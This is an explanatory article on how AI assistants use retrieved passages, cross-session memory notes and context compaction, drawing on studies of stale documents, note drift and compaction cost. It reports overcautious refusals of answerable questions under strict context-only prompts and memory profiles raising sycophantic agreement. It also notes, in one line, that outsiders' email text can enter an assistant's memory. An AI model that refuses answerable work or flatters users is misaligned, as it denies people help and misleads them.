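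Tamang and colleagues came closer to separating the effect of the search tool from that of the loop. On 51 questions about the Gujarat accounts, an agent that could search for words and read any stretch of the document answered 58.8% correctly. An agent with the same loop but an embedding tool answered 27.5% correctly. A single embedding search scored 15.7%, or 35.3% after tuning. But a BM25 search was statistically indistinguishable from the word-search agent, so on this document the benefit seems to come from matching words rather than from searching repeatedly. Embeddings should be at their weakest on financial accounts, which are full of near-identical figures.

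The right search method for the office depends on the question. Word search suits looking up a contract number, but a question like "what did we promise the supplier about late deliveries?" calls for embeddings, or for an agent that can try several phrasings.

### When a passage contradicts the weights

Even when the search returns the right passage, that passage may contradict what the model learned in training. Current models usually answer from the passage. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) placed a false sentence before each of 450 questions, such as one naming the wrong director for a film. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%.

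The model switched to the false answer less often, about 85% of the time, if it had already given its own answer in an earlier turn. It also switched less often on well-known facts. GPT-5.5 switched on 95% of the most obscure facts and 71% of the most famous. Instructions had a far larger effect. In a smaller test, both models followed the false sentence every time when told to use only the document. When told to use their own knowledge, Claude followed it 8% of the time and GPT-5.5 6%.

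GPT-5.5 answered only 62% of the questions correctly without a document, but its gaps in knowledge don't explain the result. When the prompt included its earlier answer, the model followed the false sentence just as often on questions it had got right. The sentences were artificial and mostly about films and other creative works, so the percentages may differ for real documents.

Retrieved text may be less likely to change a model's answer when the fact in question changes over time. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) summarises experiments that found this effect and showed that a fact's tendency to change predicted the model's resistance better than the fact's popularity did. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect, but tested stable facts and used the number of edits to a database entry as a proxy for change.

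Most offices want the model to defer to the retrieved passage. A supplier's contract, for example, is a more reliable source for a number it contains than the model's weights are. But deferring is a mistake when the passage is wrong, and the model has few ways to tell whether it is.

### Out-of-date passages

A retrieved passage may have been correct when it was written but be outdated now. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and platform rules, including medical advice that authorities later withdrew. They gave models one outdated document with each question, and counted only the questions that a model had answered correctly without a document. With the outdated document, GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers.

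That figure may be at the high end, because many of the study's prompts included an instruction to follow the document if it conflicted with prior knowledge. Without that instruction, two small models, one from the Llama family and one from the Qwen family, gave up 30% and 37% of their correct medical answers. With it, they gave up 66% and 75%. In another part of the study, four open-weight models followed up-to-date documents in 97% to 100% of trials, so they evidently used old and new documents in much the same way.

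Models rarely adjusted their answers based on dates alone. For 50 of the reversals, the researchers kept the document the same and changed only the date on which the model was supposed to be answering, so the advice was still valid on some dates but not on others. When the prompt also stated when the advice had stopped applying, a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters switched to the current answer in all 50 cases.

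In the example of the office's moved launch, embedding search can't be relied on to rank the new notice above the old one, because the two are nearly identical apart from one number. The model may then receive both notices, or only the old one. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes the same problem with a policy that changes from 30 days to 60. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) reports four tests on changing software facts, in which an ordinary retrieval system gave the outdated value 15% to 40% of the time when it had to answer. A system that removed the old value from the store as soon as a new one arrived gave it at most 3% of the time.

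The office may later need to know what the date used to be, so removing old values can cause problems. A note such as "3 May, replaced by 17 May" preserves the history and shows the model which date applies. Ranking newer documents higher is a weaker remedy. In tests by Ahmed and colleagues, it cut the share of overturned answers by 5 to 10 percentage points when the dates on documents were accurate, but wrong dates could make matters worse.

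### Passages that lack the answer

A passage can be relevant but lack the information needed to answer the question. An email may mention that the supplier's contract is ready and leave out the number. The model should then search again or say that it doesn't know, but it often answers anyway. In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026), models answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of questions whose passages didn't contain enough information. They also refused up to 29.7% of questions whose passages did contain enough. The paper cites an earlier experiment in which wrong answers rose from 10.2% with no passages to 66.1% with insufficient ones. Relevant text seems to make a model more willing to answer even when the text lacks the information it needs.

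Stricter instructions can also make a model decline questions it could answer. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) describes a model instructed to answer only from the context. When it received three true but off-topic passages, it declined to answer in all 147 runs, although it knew many of the answers. Even with ordinary search results, it was about six points less accurate than with no context. For example, it correctly named the San Francisco 49ers as Colin Kaepernick's team when it had no passages, but replied that it had too little information when it was given some.

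Newer models also have trouble judging whether they have enough information. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) tested four recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on clinical questions, many with missing or uncertain details. An automated judge found unsafe overconfidence in 49.3% of the answers, and in 24.7% when the prompt told the models to consider whether the evidence was sufficient. The gain depended on which judge scored the answers, and because the questions involved no search, the results are only indirect evidence about retrieval.

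Near-matches are harder to guard against because they look like the answer. The office's store might contain last year's contract with the same supplier, which has the right name and layout but the wrong number. *CLADE* (2026) tested a mild form of this with 856 medical questions. Some passages accurately named the broader family that the answer belonged to, such as a group of diseases, but not the answer itself. Others mentioned neither. Three small models were 13.8 percentage points less likely to abstain when they saw the family name, even though it didn't give them the detail they needed to answer.

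When an agent searches repeatedly, a near-match can also misdirect every later step. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) tested agents on chemistry questions that required several searches. Sometimes an agent fixed on a similar but wrong family of compounds and kept searching within it. Accuracy was 30.9% in those runs and 84.8% in the rest. Harder questions probably led to more of these mistakes, so the mistakes may not account for the whole gap. Still, an agent has to recognise a bad search before it can correct it, and a near-match gives it little reason to suspect a problem.

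### How much retrieval adds to pretraining

A developer can train a model on a document, put the document in a retrieval store, or do both. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied this choice in *To Memorize or to Retrieve* by training models with between 30 million and 3 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. They then gave the models stores of various sizes, drawn from the same source, and tested them on nine sets of questions. For each question, an embedding search returned five passages, which the software placed before the question. The researchers mainly measured how much probability a model gave to the correct answer.

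A store with one token per model parameter gave a median 91% of the largest gain observed. For the 3-billion-parameter model, that is a store of 3 billion tokens. Larger stores, up to 20 tokens per parameter, added little.

The second, more surprising finding is that for models with 728 million parameters or more, a store of text they had already seen in training provided 72% to 92% of the gain from a store of new text. Training on a passage evidently didn't make its contents fully available to these models, and putting the passage in the context recovered some of what they had failed to learn or recall. This is consistent with the gap between encoding and recall in much larger models, and with the experiments in which models could use a fact in context but not from memory. The advantage of new text was largest for models with little pretraining.

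Retrieval raised the probability given to the correct answer more in smaller models. On most of the multiple-choice tests, however, it raised accuracy more in larger and better-trained models, perhaps because they are better at using a passage to choose between options.

These numbers may not hold for frontier models. The largest model in the study has less than a hundredth of the parameters of Llama 3.1 405B. At one stored token per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B would need a store of 405 billion tokens, about 20 times the size of the largest store in the experiments. The improvement in probability per stored token shrank as models grew and had mostly levelled off by 3 billion parameters, which suggests that frontier models would gain less. But the accuracy results suggest the opposite, and frontier models have had far more training in using documents. The search was also basic, with one query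 per question and no re-ranking. Queries closer to the answer improved retrieval on questions that depend on knowledge.

The 91% figure also reflects general questions and a random sample of the web, where many pages repeat the same facts, so a modest sample contains most of them. But if the contract number appears on only one page of an office's files, a store without that page can't supply the number, however much other text it holds.

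## Memory summaries: notes carried from one session to the next

Someone who talks to an assistant every day soon has thousands of pages of old chats, most of which will never matter again. A memory system has a model summarize the parts that seem useful, then supplies the summary to later sessions.

### From a conversation to a note and back

Suppose a user in the imagined office asks for help with a press release on 20 March and mentions that the launch has moved from 3 May to 17 May. A typical system handles this in five steps:

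1. A model decides what is worth keeping. The new date probably is, while a request to shorten the second paragraph probably isn't.
2. The model writes the fact as a note, such as "Launch moved to 17 May".
3. The system merges the note with older ones. In one design that *StaleBench* (2026) tests, it finds the five stored facts most similar to the new one, has a model decide whether to keep, rewrite or delete each of them, and then adds the new one.
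4. In a later session, the system chooses which notes to use. A short profile can go in whole, but a long list needs a search, often with embeddings.
5. Software places the chosen notes in the context, and the model reads them like any other text.

In the first step, the model has to predict what later sessions will need. In a chat about a press release, the supplier's contract number looks like a passing detail, but if the model leaves it out, the later steps can't recover it.

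The fourth step matters most for standing instructions, because a search based on the user's message can easily miss them. If the system puts a whole profile into every session, a rule such as "Delete nothing until I confirm" is always there, provided the profile contains it.

Two systems from 2023 established much of this design. Park, O'Brien and colleagues, in *Generative Agents*, built a simulated town in which language models played 25 characters. Each character had a growing list of observations, and the software chose which ones to show the model by adding three scores:

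score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency fell with time, importance was a model's rating of how much the event mattered, and relevance was the embedding similarity to the current situation. Each score was between 0 and 1. If someone asks about the launch, a week-old note about it might score 0.5 + 0.8 + 0.9 = 2.2, while a note about lunch an hour ago might score 1.0 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.2. The characters also wrote "reflections", general conclusions from their observations, and stored those in the same list.

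Packer and colleagues based *MemGPT* on the way an operating system moves data between a computer's fast memory and its disk. They gave a language model tools to edit a small block of notes that stayed in its context and to search a larger store outside it. The system is now a product called Letta.

### Four ways to keep notes

Current systems differ mainly in the form of the notes. Some, including ChatGPT's current memory, keep a running profile, a single text about the user that a model revises as it learns more. A profile is short enough to read in full, but with each revision the model may change sentences that were already right.

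Other systems keep a list of separate notes, as ChatGPT's older "saved memories" feature does. A user can delete one item without changing the rest. But the list may grow too long to load, and its items may contradict each other.

A third form is a graph, in which each fact is a link between two things, such as a link from the launch to its date. *MoM* (2026) describes Graphiti, graph software from the company Zep that stores times with its links and keeps old links after newer information replaces them. A system can therefore use such a graph to answer questions about the past, if the model that reads the conversation extracts the right links.

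Finally, a model can keep notes in ordinary files and edit them itself, as Claude Code does with its notes file. People can easily open and correct such a file, but the model has to organise it well, particularly when the software loads only the beginning.

### What ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini remember

OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes two versions of ChatGPT's memory. The newer one continually updates a broad summary drawn from past chats and, depending on the user's plan and region, from uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. The older one keeps a list of items that the user asked ChatGPT to remember or that it saved on its own. ChatGPT also searches past chats when it judges that this would improve an answer.

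Users can read and correct ChatGPT's memory summary, but it may omit things that ChatGPT can still use. The list of sources that sometimes appears under an answer may also be incomplete. The "Don't mention this again" option makes ChatGPT bring a subject up less often but doesn't delete anything. To remove a saved memory fully, a user has to delete the memory, the chat it came from, and any other copies in files or connected apps. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. If a user turns memory off and later turns it back on, ChatGPT may relearn things from chats still in the history.

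Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives OpenAI's own scores for the newer design. Factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, and adherence to users' preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%. A background process that OpenAI calls "dreaming" selects the material.

Claude used to summarise a user's chats every 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, it now saves separate topics during the chat, though some business customers still have the old version. For example, if a deadline moves, the next conversation can use that information straight away. On paid plans, Claude can also use retrieval-augmented generation to search past chats when the user asks about them, which may find details that the notes left out.

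The user can read, edit or delete each topic in the settings. By default, Claude doesn't save sensitive subjects such as health, religion or politics. It never saves certain details, including government ID numbers and financial account numbers, even on request. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, memory is on by default for individual plans. In the old version, deleting a chat removed its contents from the summary, but now the notes made from it stay until the user deletes them separately.

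Google's Gemini has long let users save facts about themselves. *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives examples such as "Remember that I don't own a car". Gemini also draws on past chats and, with permission, on apps such as Gmail and Photos. *Personal Intelligence* says that Gemini decides whether any of these would help with a question, but does not say whether it searches the old chats or reads a summary of them.

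In November 2026 Google began rolling out a page that shows what Gemini has remembered. Keverenge (2026) reports in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit* that the page sorts personal details into categories such as work and relationships, lets users edit or remove them, and keeps a history of changes. Officially the page is for adults in the United States with a paid plan, though Keverenge also found it working on a free account abroad.

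Because these notes are ordinary text, users can move them from one company's model to another's more easily than anyone can move a fact between two models' weights. Google's *Release Notes* describe how to import a summary from another assistant into Gemini. The user pastes a suggested prompt into the other assistant, which writes a summary of what it remembers. The user then copies that summary into Gemini.

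### The moved launch in two kinds of list

By late March, the office assistant might hold these three notes:

- 12 January: The launch is on 3 May.
- 2 February: Invitations go out three weeks before the launch, on 12 April.
- 20 March: The launch has moved to 17 May.

An append-only list keeps every note in use, so a search for the launch date may return only the January note. If the search returns both that note and the newer one, with their dates, the model has a fair chance of choosing correctly.

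A system that retires old notes has to detect that the January and March notes give different dates for the same thing. It then marks the January note "replaced on 20 March" and stops supplying it unless the user asks what the date used to be.

Neither list fixes the invitations, which should now go out on 26 April. The February note doesn't directly contradict the new launch date, so a system that compares notes one pair at a time may leave it alone. *MemShift* (2026), a paper about this problem, describes StateMem, a method from another paper. StateMem records which notes depend on which others when it first stores them. If a note changes, the software flags everything that depends on it, and a model recalculates a flagged value when someone needs it. These links miss any note that becomes relevant to a value only after the system has stored that value. The recalculation can also go wrong.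 In one category of changed values that *MemShift* tested, a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, got fewer than half right even when given all the evidence.

Keeping the January note when the date changes can help a system answer questions about the earlier date. In tests reported in *PACMI* (2026), a system whose model rewrites notes in place answered only 42% of questions about earlier values correctly, while two designs that kept the old notes answered nearly all of them correctly.

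Letting a model delete notes carries a different risk. When *StaleBench* tested the design that keeps, rewrites or deletes the five nearest facts, outdated answers fell to 1.3%. But the search results afterwards contained no version of 13.3% of the facts, because the model had also deleted facts about other people or things that the new statement didn't affect. A system that only marks notes as replaced can undo such a mistake.

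### When old notes are worse than none

An outdated note can do more harm than an empty memory. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulation where a fixed program, rather than a language model, carried out the tasks. Each run had 160 tasks, and the program had to use the tool that a hidden rule currently accepted. The rule reversed for the third group of 40 tasks, and the program could discover this only by trying a tool and seeing whether it worked.

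| Memory | Success after the reversal |
|---|---|
| Keeps every note in use | 21.0% |
| Replaces a note after a success with another tool | 21.0% |
| No memory | 30.9% |
| Clears all notes after detecting failures | 79.6% |
| Retires notes that recent results contradict | 95.0% |

The program sometimes chose the right tool without notes, but kept choosing the wrong one when it had the old notes. Replacing notes didn't help because this version saved a new note only after succeeding, and the old note made success less likely.

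The best method counts how many times each note has led to success (s) or failure (f), and retires the note if (s + 1)/(s + f + 2) falls below 0.3 after at least five results. This test alone would be slow, since a note with ten successes would need 25 failures to be retired. A second test therefore uses only recent results and can retire a note after about three failures. The program failed two of the 40 tasks on average, a 95% success rate, and most failures came while it was finding out that the rule had changed.

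Zhou and colleagues also give a condition for when memory does harm. If the system supplies an outdated note with probability q and the model follows it with probability η, the note causes errors in at least qη of cases. Memory lowers overall accuracy when qη exceeds the accuracy gained from notes that are still correct. For example, if the system supplies an outdated note for 60% of questions and the model follows it half the time, the correct notes have to raise accuracy by more than 30 percentage points to make up for it.

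The simulation shows that this can happen, but its percentages don't apply to chat assistants. A moved launch is also an easier case, because someone announces the new date, so the system doesn't have to infer it from failures. In a separate test with announced changes, the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 58.3% of questions correctly when the system kept every note and 89.0% when each new value replaced the old one. The more elaborate method also scored 89.0%. So for the launch date, replacing the note would be enough, as long as the system kept the old one separately for questions about the past.

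These experiments also labelled each note by subject, so the system could tell which notes were about the same thing. In an office, one note may say "the launch" and another "the day the shop goes live" for the same event. When Zhou and colleagues corrupted 20% of the labels in the simulation, the success rate after the reversal fell from 95.0% to 77.7%. On the longest version of the language-model test, the method answered nothing correctly, while the list that kept every note scored 35%.

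### How notes become wrong

A note can be wrong from the start because the model recorded its own conclusion instead of what the user said. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) describes a case where a model recorded someone's plans as an ongoing activity and inferred a relationship between separate facts that the conversations never established. If the office user says "we may move the launch to 17 May", a note that reads "launch moved to 17 May" is already false, and a model reading it in a later session can't tell that the move was only a possibility. Some products infer details about users by design. Gemini Enterprise, Google's version of Gemini for businesses, infers a user's location and preferred style from recent conversations, according to Google Cloud's *Configure personalization and memory*.

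A model may also add facts from its own weights to its notes. In one *StaleBench* experiment, the notes included the correct fact that Sagan rode for Team TotalEnergies in 2022 and 2023, but none of the statements the system received had mentioned it. About a quarter of the top-ranked notes named a year after 2020, beyond the period the test covered. The answering model got 61.3% of questions right with these notes, compared with 83.3% when a smaller model had written the notes. Part of the loss comes from the test, which counts later facts as wrong. But an office checking what a contract specified at signing also needs to exclude later facts, and that is harder when a note mixes the contract with the model's general knowledge.

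Repeated rewriting adds further errors. *Memory Is a Derivation* tracked notes through several rounds of extraction and merging and counted how many had the wrong time or the wrong status, such as a plan recorded as something that had happened.

| Model writing the notes | Wrong time, at first | Wrong time, round 4 | Wrong status, at first | Wrong status, round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 8.4% | 69.7% | 15.8% | 78.1% |
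| Qwen | 7.0% | 91.1% | 12.0% | 92.6% |

The notes differed between rounds in more than the number of rewrites, so the table doesn't show that rewriting alone caused the increase. Rewriting is still a plausible cause, because each rewrite starts from the previous note rather than from the conversation, and words like "may" or "planned" are easily dropped to keep a sentence short.

The original conversation could show whether a note is accurate, if the note still pointed to it. "The launch is next Friday" is useless without the date on which someone said it. Claude's notes can outlast the chats they came from, so a user who deletes a chat can no longer check the note against it. A system can avoid much of this by storing the user's exact words and the date beside each note, and by consulting those words whenever it rewrites the note.

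Text from outsiders, such as an email the assistant reads for the user, can also enter the notes and affect later sessions.

### Personal details in unrelated answers

Even an accurate note can make an answer worse. The software developer Simon Willison gave an example in *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier* (2025). He asked ChatGPT to edit a photo so that his dog wore a pelican costume. ChatGPT also added a Half Moon Bay sign in the background, because it had picked up from earlier chats that he lived near there. This single example doesn't show how often this happens, but the cause is the same as in retrieval, where models tend to use whatever passages they receive.

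A note's effect is harder to notice when it changes an answer without appearing in it. OpenAI says ChatGPT may use remembered details to write its web searches, for example by adding a user's diet to a search for restaurants. That helps when the user is choosing where to eat dinner, but it's a nuisance when they're choosing a restaurant for a client, and they may not be able to tell from the answer that the search left out most of the options. A user who suspects this can ask the question again in a temporary chat, which can start without any personal notes, and compare the answers.

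Notes about a user can also make a model more inclined to agree with that user. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain, Park and colleagues collected two weeks of conversations from 38 people and tested models with and without this material. Agreement tended to rise when the models had it, most of all when it took the form of a memory profile, though the models differed. Because the experiment only compares having notes with having none, it doesn't show that agreement keeps rising as a profile gets longer. Even a one-off increase is a problem, though, for an assistant that is supposed to check its user's reasoning.

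### What LongMemEval measures

*LongMemEval* (2024) is one of the standard tests of memory in chat assistants. A system receives a long history of conversations and then answers questions that test five abilities:

- finding a particular fact from an earlier chat
- combining facts from several sessions
- reasoning about when things happened
- using the latest value after a fact has changed
- declining to answer when the history doesn't contain the answer

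There are 500 questions, and *Memanto* (2026) reports that the longest histories exceed a million tokens. The moved launch would belong to the fourth group.

When the test appeared, commercial assistants did much worse on long histories. Scores are now high. In Sen and colleagues' comparison of word search and embedding search, the best agents answered 93.1% of a 116-question subset correctly. *Memanto* relays a concern that, as context windows grow, scores on such tests increasingly reflect the underlying model's reasoning ability rather than the quality of the memory system.

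One way to separate the two is to give the model the right conversations, so that errors can't come from a failed search or a bad note. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) did this with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which still got 36 of 306 questions (about 12%) wrong. Better notes would not have supplied any missing information, because the model already had the evidence. Automated judges attributed 16 of the 36 errors to the model losing track of which value was current. This cause accounted for 10 of 14 errors on questions that depended on several sessions, but only 2 of 8 on questions about a simple update. These counts are small, and human annotators tended to blame this cause less often than the automated judges did.

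### From recalling a fact to using it

LongMemEval tests recall with direct questions. In real work, an agent has to recognise when an old fact matters, even though nobody asks about it. *MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 701 tasks, each divided into sessions that depend on earlier ones. In a shopping task, the agent might buy a television in one session and have to choose a stand that fits it in a later one. In a travel task, a new member of the group may want to have dinner with Rebecca on the second day, so the agent needs the plan it made for her.

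The table shows how often an agent built on GPT-5-mini completed a whole task with different kinds of memory. The average weights each column equally.

| Memory | Shopping | Travel | Web search | Maths | Physics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in the context | 1% | 0% | 6% | 21% | 50% | 16% |
| Letta | 0% | 0% | 16% | 11% | 45% | 14% |
| Mem0, list of notes | 0% | 0% | 24% | 18% | 25% | 13% |
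| Mem0, graph | 0% | 0% | 15% | 19% | 25% | 12% |
| Word search over the raw history | 0% | 0% | 28% | 18% | 40% | 17% |
| Embedding search over the raw history | 0% | 0% | 23% | 25% | 50% | 20% |

Systems that score nearly perfectly on older recall tests did poorly here, and those that write notes did no better on average than keeping the history. Notes helped in the web-search tasks, where a single session can exceed 120,000 tokens. They helped less where the agent needed an exact earlier result, such as a step in a proof. In those tasks, searching the raw history remained more effective as the number of sessions grew, presumably because the summaries had dropped the details. Letta also averaged 133 seconds per session, compared with 74 for the full history.

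The near-zero scores understate what the agents achieved. With the full history, the agent made 58% of its purchases correctly. If its errors were independent, it would get all six purchases in a task right only about 4% of the time (0.58⁶). Because scores were low even with the full history, missing notes can't be the main problem. Some of the tasks are very hard, such as deriving results from physics research papers, and there are only 20 of those. The comparison is even less informative with a weaker model. When *Harness the Memory* (2026) reran two of the subjects with Qwen3-8B, every kind of memory scored low, and in travel planning they all scored between 2.6% and 4.0% even with partial credit.

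*When Does Memory Help?* (2026) measured more directly whether agents use the information they have. In 55 episodes of its hardest tasks, the system placed the correct, latest value in the agent's context, but the agent acted on it in only 30. Better search barely changed this. When a task needed several facts at once, agents with a clean, complete transcript ignored up to half of the facts they had. The study was small, but it explains how a system can pass a recall test and still fail its user. For example, an assistant may correctly give the launch date as 17 May when asked, then an hour later book the venue for 3 May.

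## Context compaction: how a long session is shortened

An agent can fill its context window in the middle of a single task. For the agent to continue, its harness has to shorten the session so far.

### The agent loop

The harness first sends the model the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the user's request. The model returns text, which may include a tool call, such as a command that prints a file. The harness runs the tool, appends the result to the conversation and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model's reply contains no tool call.

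*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes a session in which Codex fixes an error in a program file. The model reads the file, finds the mistake on line 42, sends a correction and runs the tests. The long test output pushes the session over its limit. To finish the job, the model still needs the user's request, the correction it made and the details of any failed test, so the shortened session must keep all three.

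Each round of a session adds text to the context window, and by default all of it stays there. If each round adds 5,000 tokens, 40 rounds fill a 200,000-token window. By then the model has processed a total of 4.1 million input tokens, because each call resends all the earlier rounds.

### From trigger to summary

Compaction usually starts before the window is full because the model that writes the summary must first read the conversation. OpenAI warns developers that anything they send for compaction must fit in the window. Context degradation is a reason to start even earlier.

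The threshold that triggers compaction varies widely. *Building an internal agent*, an engineer's account of a company's in-house assistant, sets it at 80% of the window. *Compaction*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), gives a default of 90% for Inspect, software for testing models. On a million-token model, Claude Code compacts at about 967,000 tokens, according to *Claude Code Context Window* (2026), a guide from the software vendor Unblocked. Users can set a lower limit or run compaction themselves between tasks.

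The harness then has a model write the summary. Anthropic explains that Claude Code does this through a separate request, which repeats the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the history, and ends with an instruction to summarise. Anthropic's *Context editing* gives the default instruction from one of the company's developer kits. Under that instruction, the summary should cover the task and its constraints, the work done so far, discoveries (including approaches that failed, and why), the next steps, and any user preferences or promises made to the user.

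In Anthropic's example, an agent has read dozens of files and its conversation is approaching 100,000 tokens. The summary is 2,000 to 3,000 tokens long. It includes the line "Found 3 deprecated dependencies" but, at least as printed, doesn't name them. If the final report has to list them, the agent must look for them again.

Next, the harness replaces the history with the summary. Claude Code also reloads the project instructions from disk. According to Anthropic, it then rereads up to five files the agent has used, starting with the most recently modified. If a file is longer than 5,000 tokens, Claude Code includes only its path, which the model can use to open the file.

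The model then continues from the summary as though it were the original conversation. If a single file is so large that it refills the window after every summary, Claude Code stops compacting after a few attempts and shows an error.

A long session may be compacted many times, with each later summary starting from the one before. If each compaction kept a random 90% of the details that will matter, 59% would be left after five rounds (0.9⁵). Real losses are unlikely to be so regular, but a detail that one summary omits can't reappear in the next unless the agent finds it again. Codex shows users a warning that repeated compaction can make the model less accurate.

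### Four coding agents compared

The table draws mainly on the survey of agents by Tirmazi and colleagues, who read the code of Codex version 0.125.0.

| Agent | When it compacts | Before summarising | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | At a token threshold set for each model | No separate step | Covers the whole conversation |
| Gemini CLI | At an adjustable share of the window | No separate step | Structured snapshot in XML, a format with labelled fields |
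| Claude Code | Near the limit, or earlier if the user chooses | Shortens large tool outputs | Covers the conversation; recent files reloaded |
| OpenCode | When the conversation exceeds the usable window | Can remove old tool outputs | Covers the conversation |

Codex seems to have a second method. Bolin's account, described earlier, has OpenAI's server return an encrypted block instead of a readable summary.

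Removing old tool outputs first takes little computation, because no model has to write anything. Tool outputs are often the bulkiest part of a session, and the agent can usually get one back by running the tool again, though a web page may have changed in the meantime. Anthropic offers this to developers as a fixed rule. By default, once the input passes 100,000 tokens, the server removes all but the three most recent tool results and leaves a placeholder for each. The context still shows that the model opened a certain file, but no longer includes the file's contents.

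*Building an internal agent* reports that its first version, which discarded old tool outputs whenever space ran out, worked poorly. The replacement puts any message over 10,000 tokens in a file and shows the model only the first 1,000 tokens. After a compaction, it also saves the old context to a file, which the agent can search for anything the summary left out.

Recent turns may also be worth handling differently, since the agent is probably still working on what they contain. In Claude Code, a user can pick a message and summarise only the conversation before it or only the conversation after it.

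### Compaction by the model's maker

Developers who build their own agents can have the company that runs the model handle compaction. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes two ways to do this. In the first, the server compacts automatically when the input reaches a threshold. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Compaction* listed a default threshold of 150,000 tokens and a minimum of 50,000. In the second, the developer requests a summary at a chosen moment. This makes it easier to keep the last few turns word for word, and the agent can keep working while the server writes the summary.

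OpenAI can also compact a conversation automatically at a threshold or when a developer explicitly triggers it. Its server may return parts of the old conversation along with the encrypted block. If a developer gave the model a new tool partway through a session, automatic compaction keeps the tool's description, but explicitly triggered compaction doesn't, so the developer has to supply it again. Unlike OpenAI's encrypted block, Anthropic's summary is readable, so a developer can check whether a detail such as a contract number is still there.

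Some researchers train models to shorten their own history. *Context Compression for LLM Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work. ReSum has an agent summarise its history at intervals, AgentFold has it condense earlier steps as it goes, and MEM1 learns what to keep in a record of limited size. Training can reward a model for finishing tasks after its history is gone, which a summarising prompt can't do. The model may learn that file paths and failed attempts tend to matter later, but it still can't predict for certain which file path will matter in a particular session.

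### The price of a fresh summary

A harness could avoid making summaries of summaries by keeping the full history and summarising it afresh at every turn. Tirmazi and colleagues work out what this would cost with Claude Fable 5, which charges $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written. For a history of 800,000 tokens and a summary of 100,000, one turn costs

0.8 × $10 + 0.1 × $50 = $13

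At 65 tokens a second, writing the summary takes about 26 minutes, and only then can the model start on the user's request.

Caching cuts the input cost from $8 to 80 cents, and the total to $5.80, because reading cached input costs a tenth of the normal price, according to Anthropic's *Maximizing the value of your Claude Code sessions*. It doesn't shorten the wait while the model writes.

The assumed summary is also very long. A 3,000-token summary, as in Anthropic's example, would cost 15 cents and take about 46 seconds to write. With cached reading, the total would be 95 cents a turn. A hundred turns would still cost $95 and add more than an hour of waiting, which helps explain why agents carry the old summary forward.

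Even occasional compaction takes a lot of time. In *Slipstream*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) found that it took 26% to 44% of total running time in agents that were built on two open-weight models and compacted at various thresholds. Their system lets the agent continue with the full context while another call writes the summary. It then compares the summary with the steps, usually two to four, that the agent took in the meantime. If the agent relied on a fact missing from the summary, the system adds it before switching the agent to the summary. This cut total running time by up to 39.7%, but the check can't catch an omission that first matters much later, say after fifty more steps.

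### Choosing items or writing a message

Tirmazi and colleagues describe a single compaction as a game. The history is a set of items, such as file names, error messages and instructions. The compactor sees the items and must fit what it keeps into a fixed budget. The model is asked a question only after this, and has to answer it from what the compactor kept.

In the selection version of the game, the compactor keeps some items unchanged and drops the rest. Clearing old tool outputs is one example of selection. The coding tool Aider also uses selection when it ranks the named parts of a program by importance and keeps as many of the top ones as fit. In the generation version, the compactor may write any message that fits the budget, including a summary in new words.

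Generation sometimes needs much less space than selection, and it never needs more, because a list of selected items is itself a message. For example, an agent might work through a known list of 1,024 files, each with a 10-bit number, and later have to report exactly which ones it has checked. A message can use one bit per file to record whether it was checked, so 1,024 bits are always enough. Selection has to keep the file numbers, which takes 10,240 bits if the agent has checked every file. Tirmazi and colleagues prove that no error-free selection method can avoid this worst case.

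This result concerns space alone. Selected text is an exact copy, whereas a model that writes new text may also write something false.

### Alice, Bob and the unknown question

Generation is equivalent to one-way communication, a problem that computer scientists have long studied. Alice has some data and sends Bob a single message. Bob receives a question and must answer it from the message alone. The communication complexity of the problem is the length of the shortest message that keeps Bob's error rate within a chosen limit.

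In compaction, the model that writes the summary plays Alice and the model that later reads it plays Bob. The theorem is that, for any set of possible questions and any permitted error rate ε,

shortest summary with error at most ε = shortest message with error at most ε

The proof is brief because both problems have the same two steps. The first turns the data into a message, and the second turns the message and a question into an answer. Every known minimum length for Alice's message therefore also applies to summaries, however capable the model that writes them. But even if a short enough message exists, a language model may be unable to write it or read it. The theorem also assumes that nobody reads the summary and then picks a question to exploit its gaps.

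A summary written before the user asks a question must lose some information. Suppose an agent has read 1,000 supplier contracts, each with a random ten-digit number. Each number takes about 33 bits, so together they take about 33,000 bits, or 4 kilobytes. A summary shorter than that has fewer possible versions than there are possible sets of numbers, so some different sets must produce the same summary. If the user asks about a number that differs between two such sets, the answer will be wrong for at least one of them. If the user had asked before the summary was written, it would have needed only that supplier's ten digits.

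A session may contain a lot of repetitive text, which can be shortened considerably without losing information. But if the session holds more independent details than the summary has room for, compaction will lose some of them.

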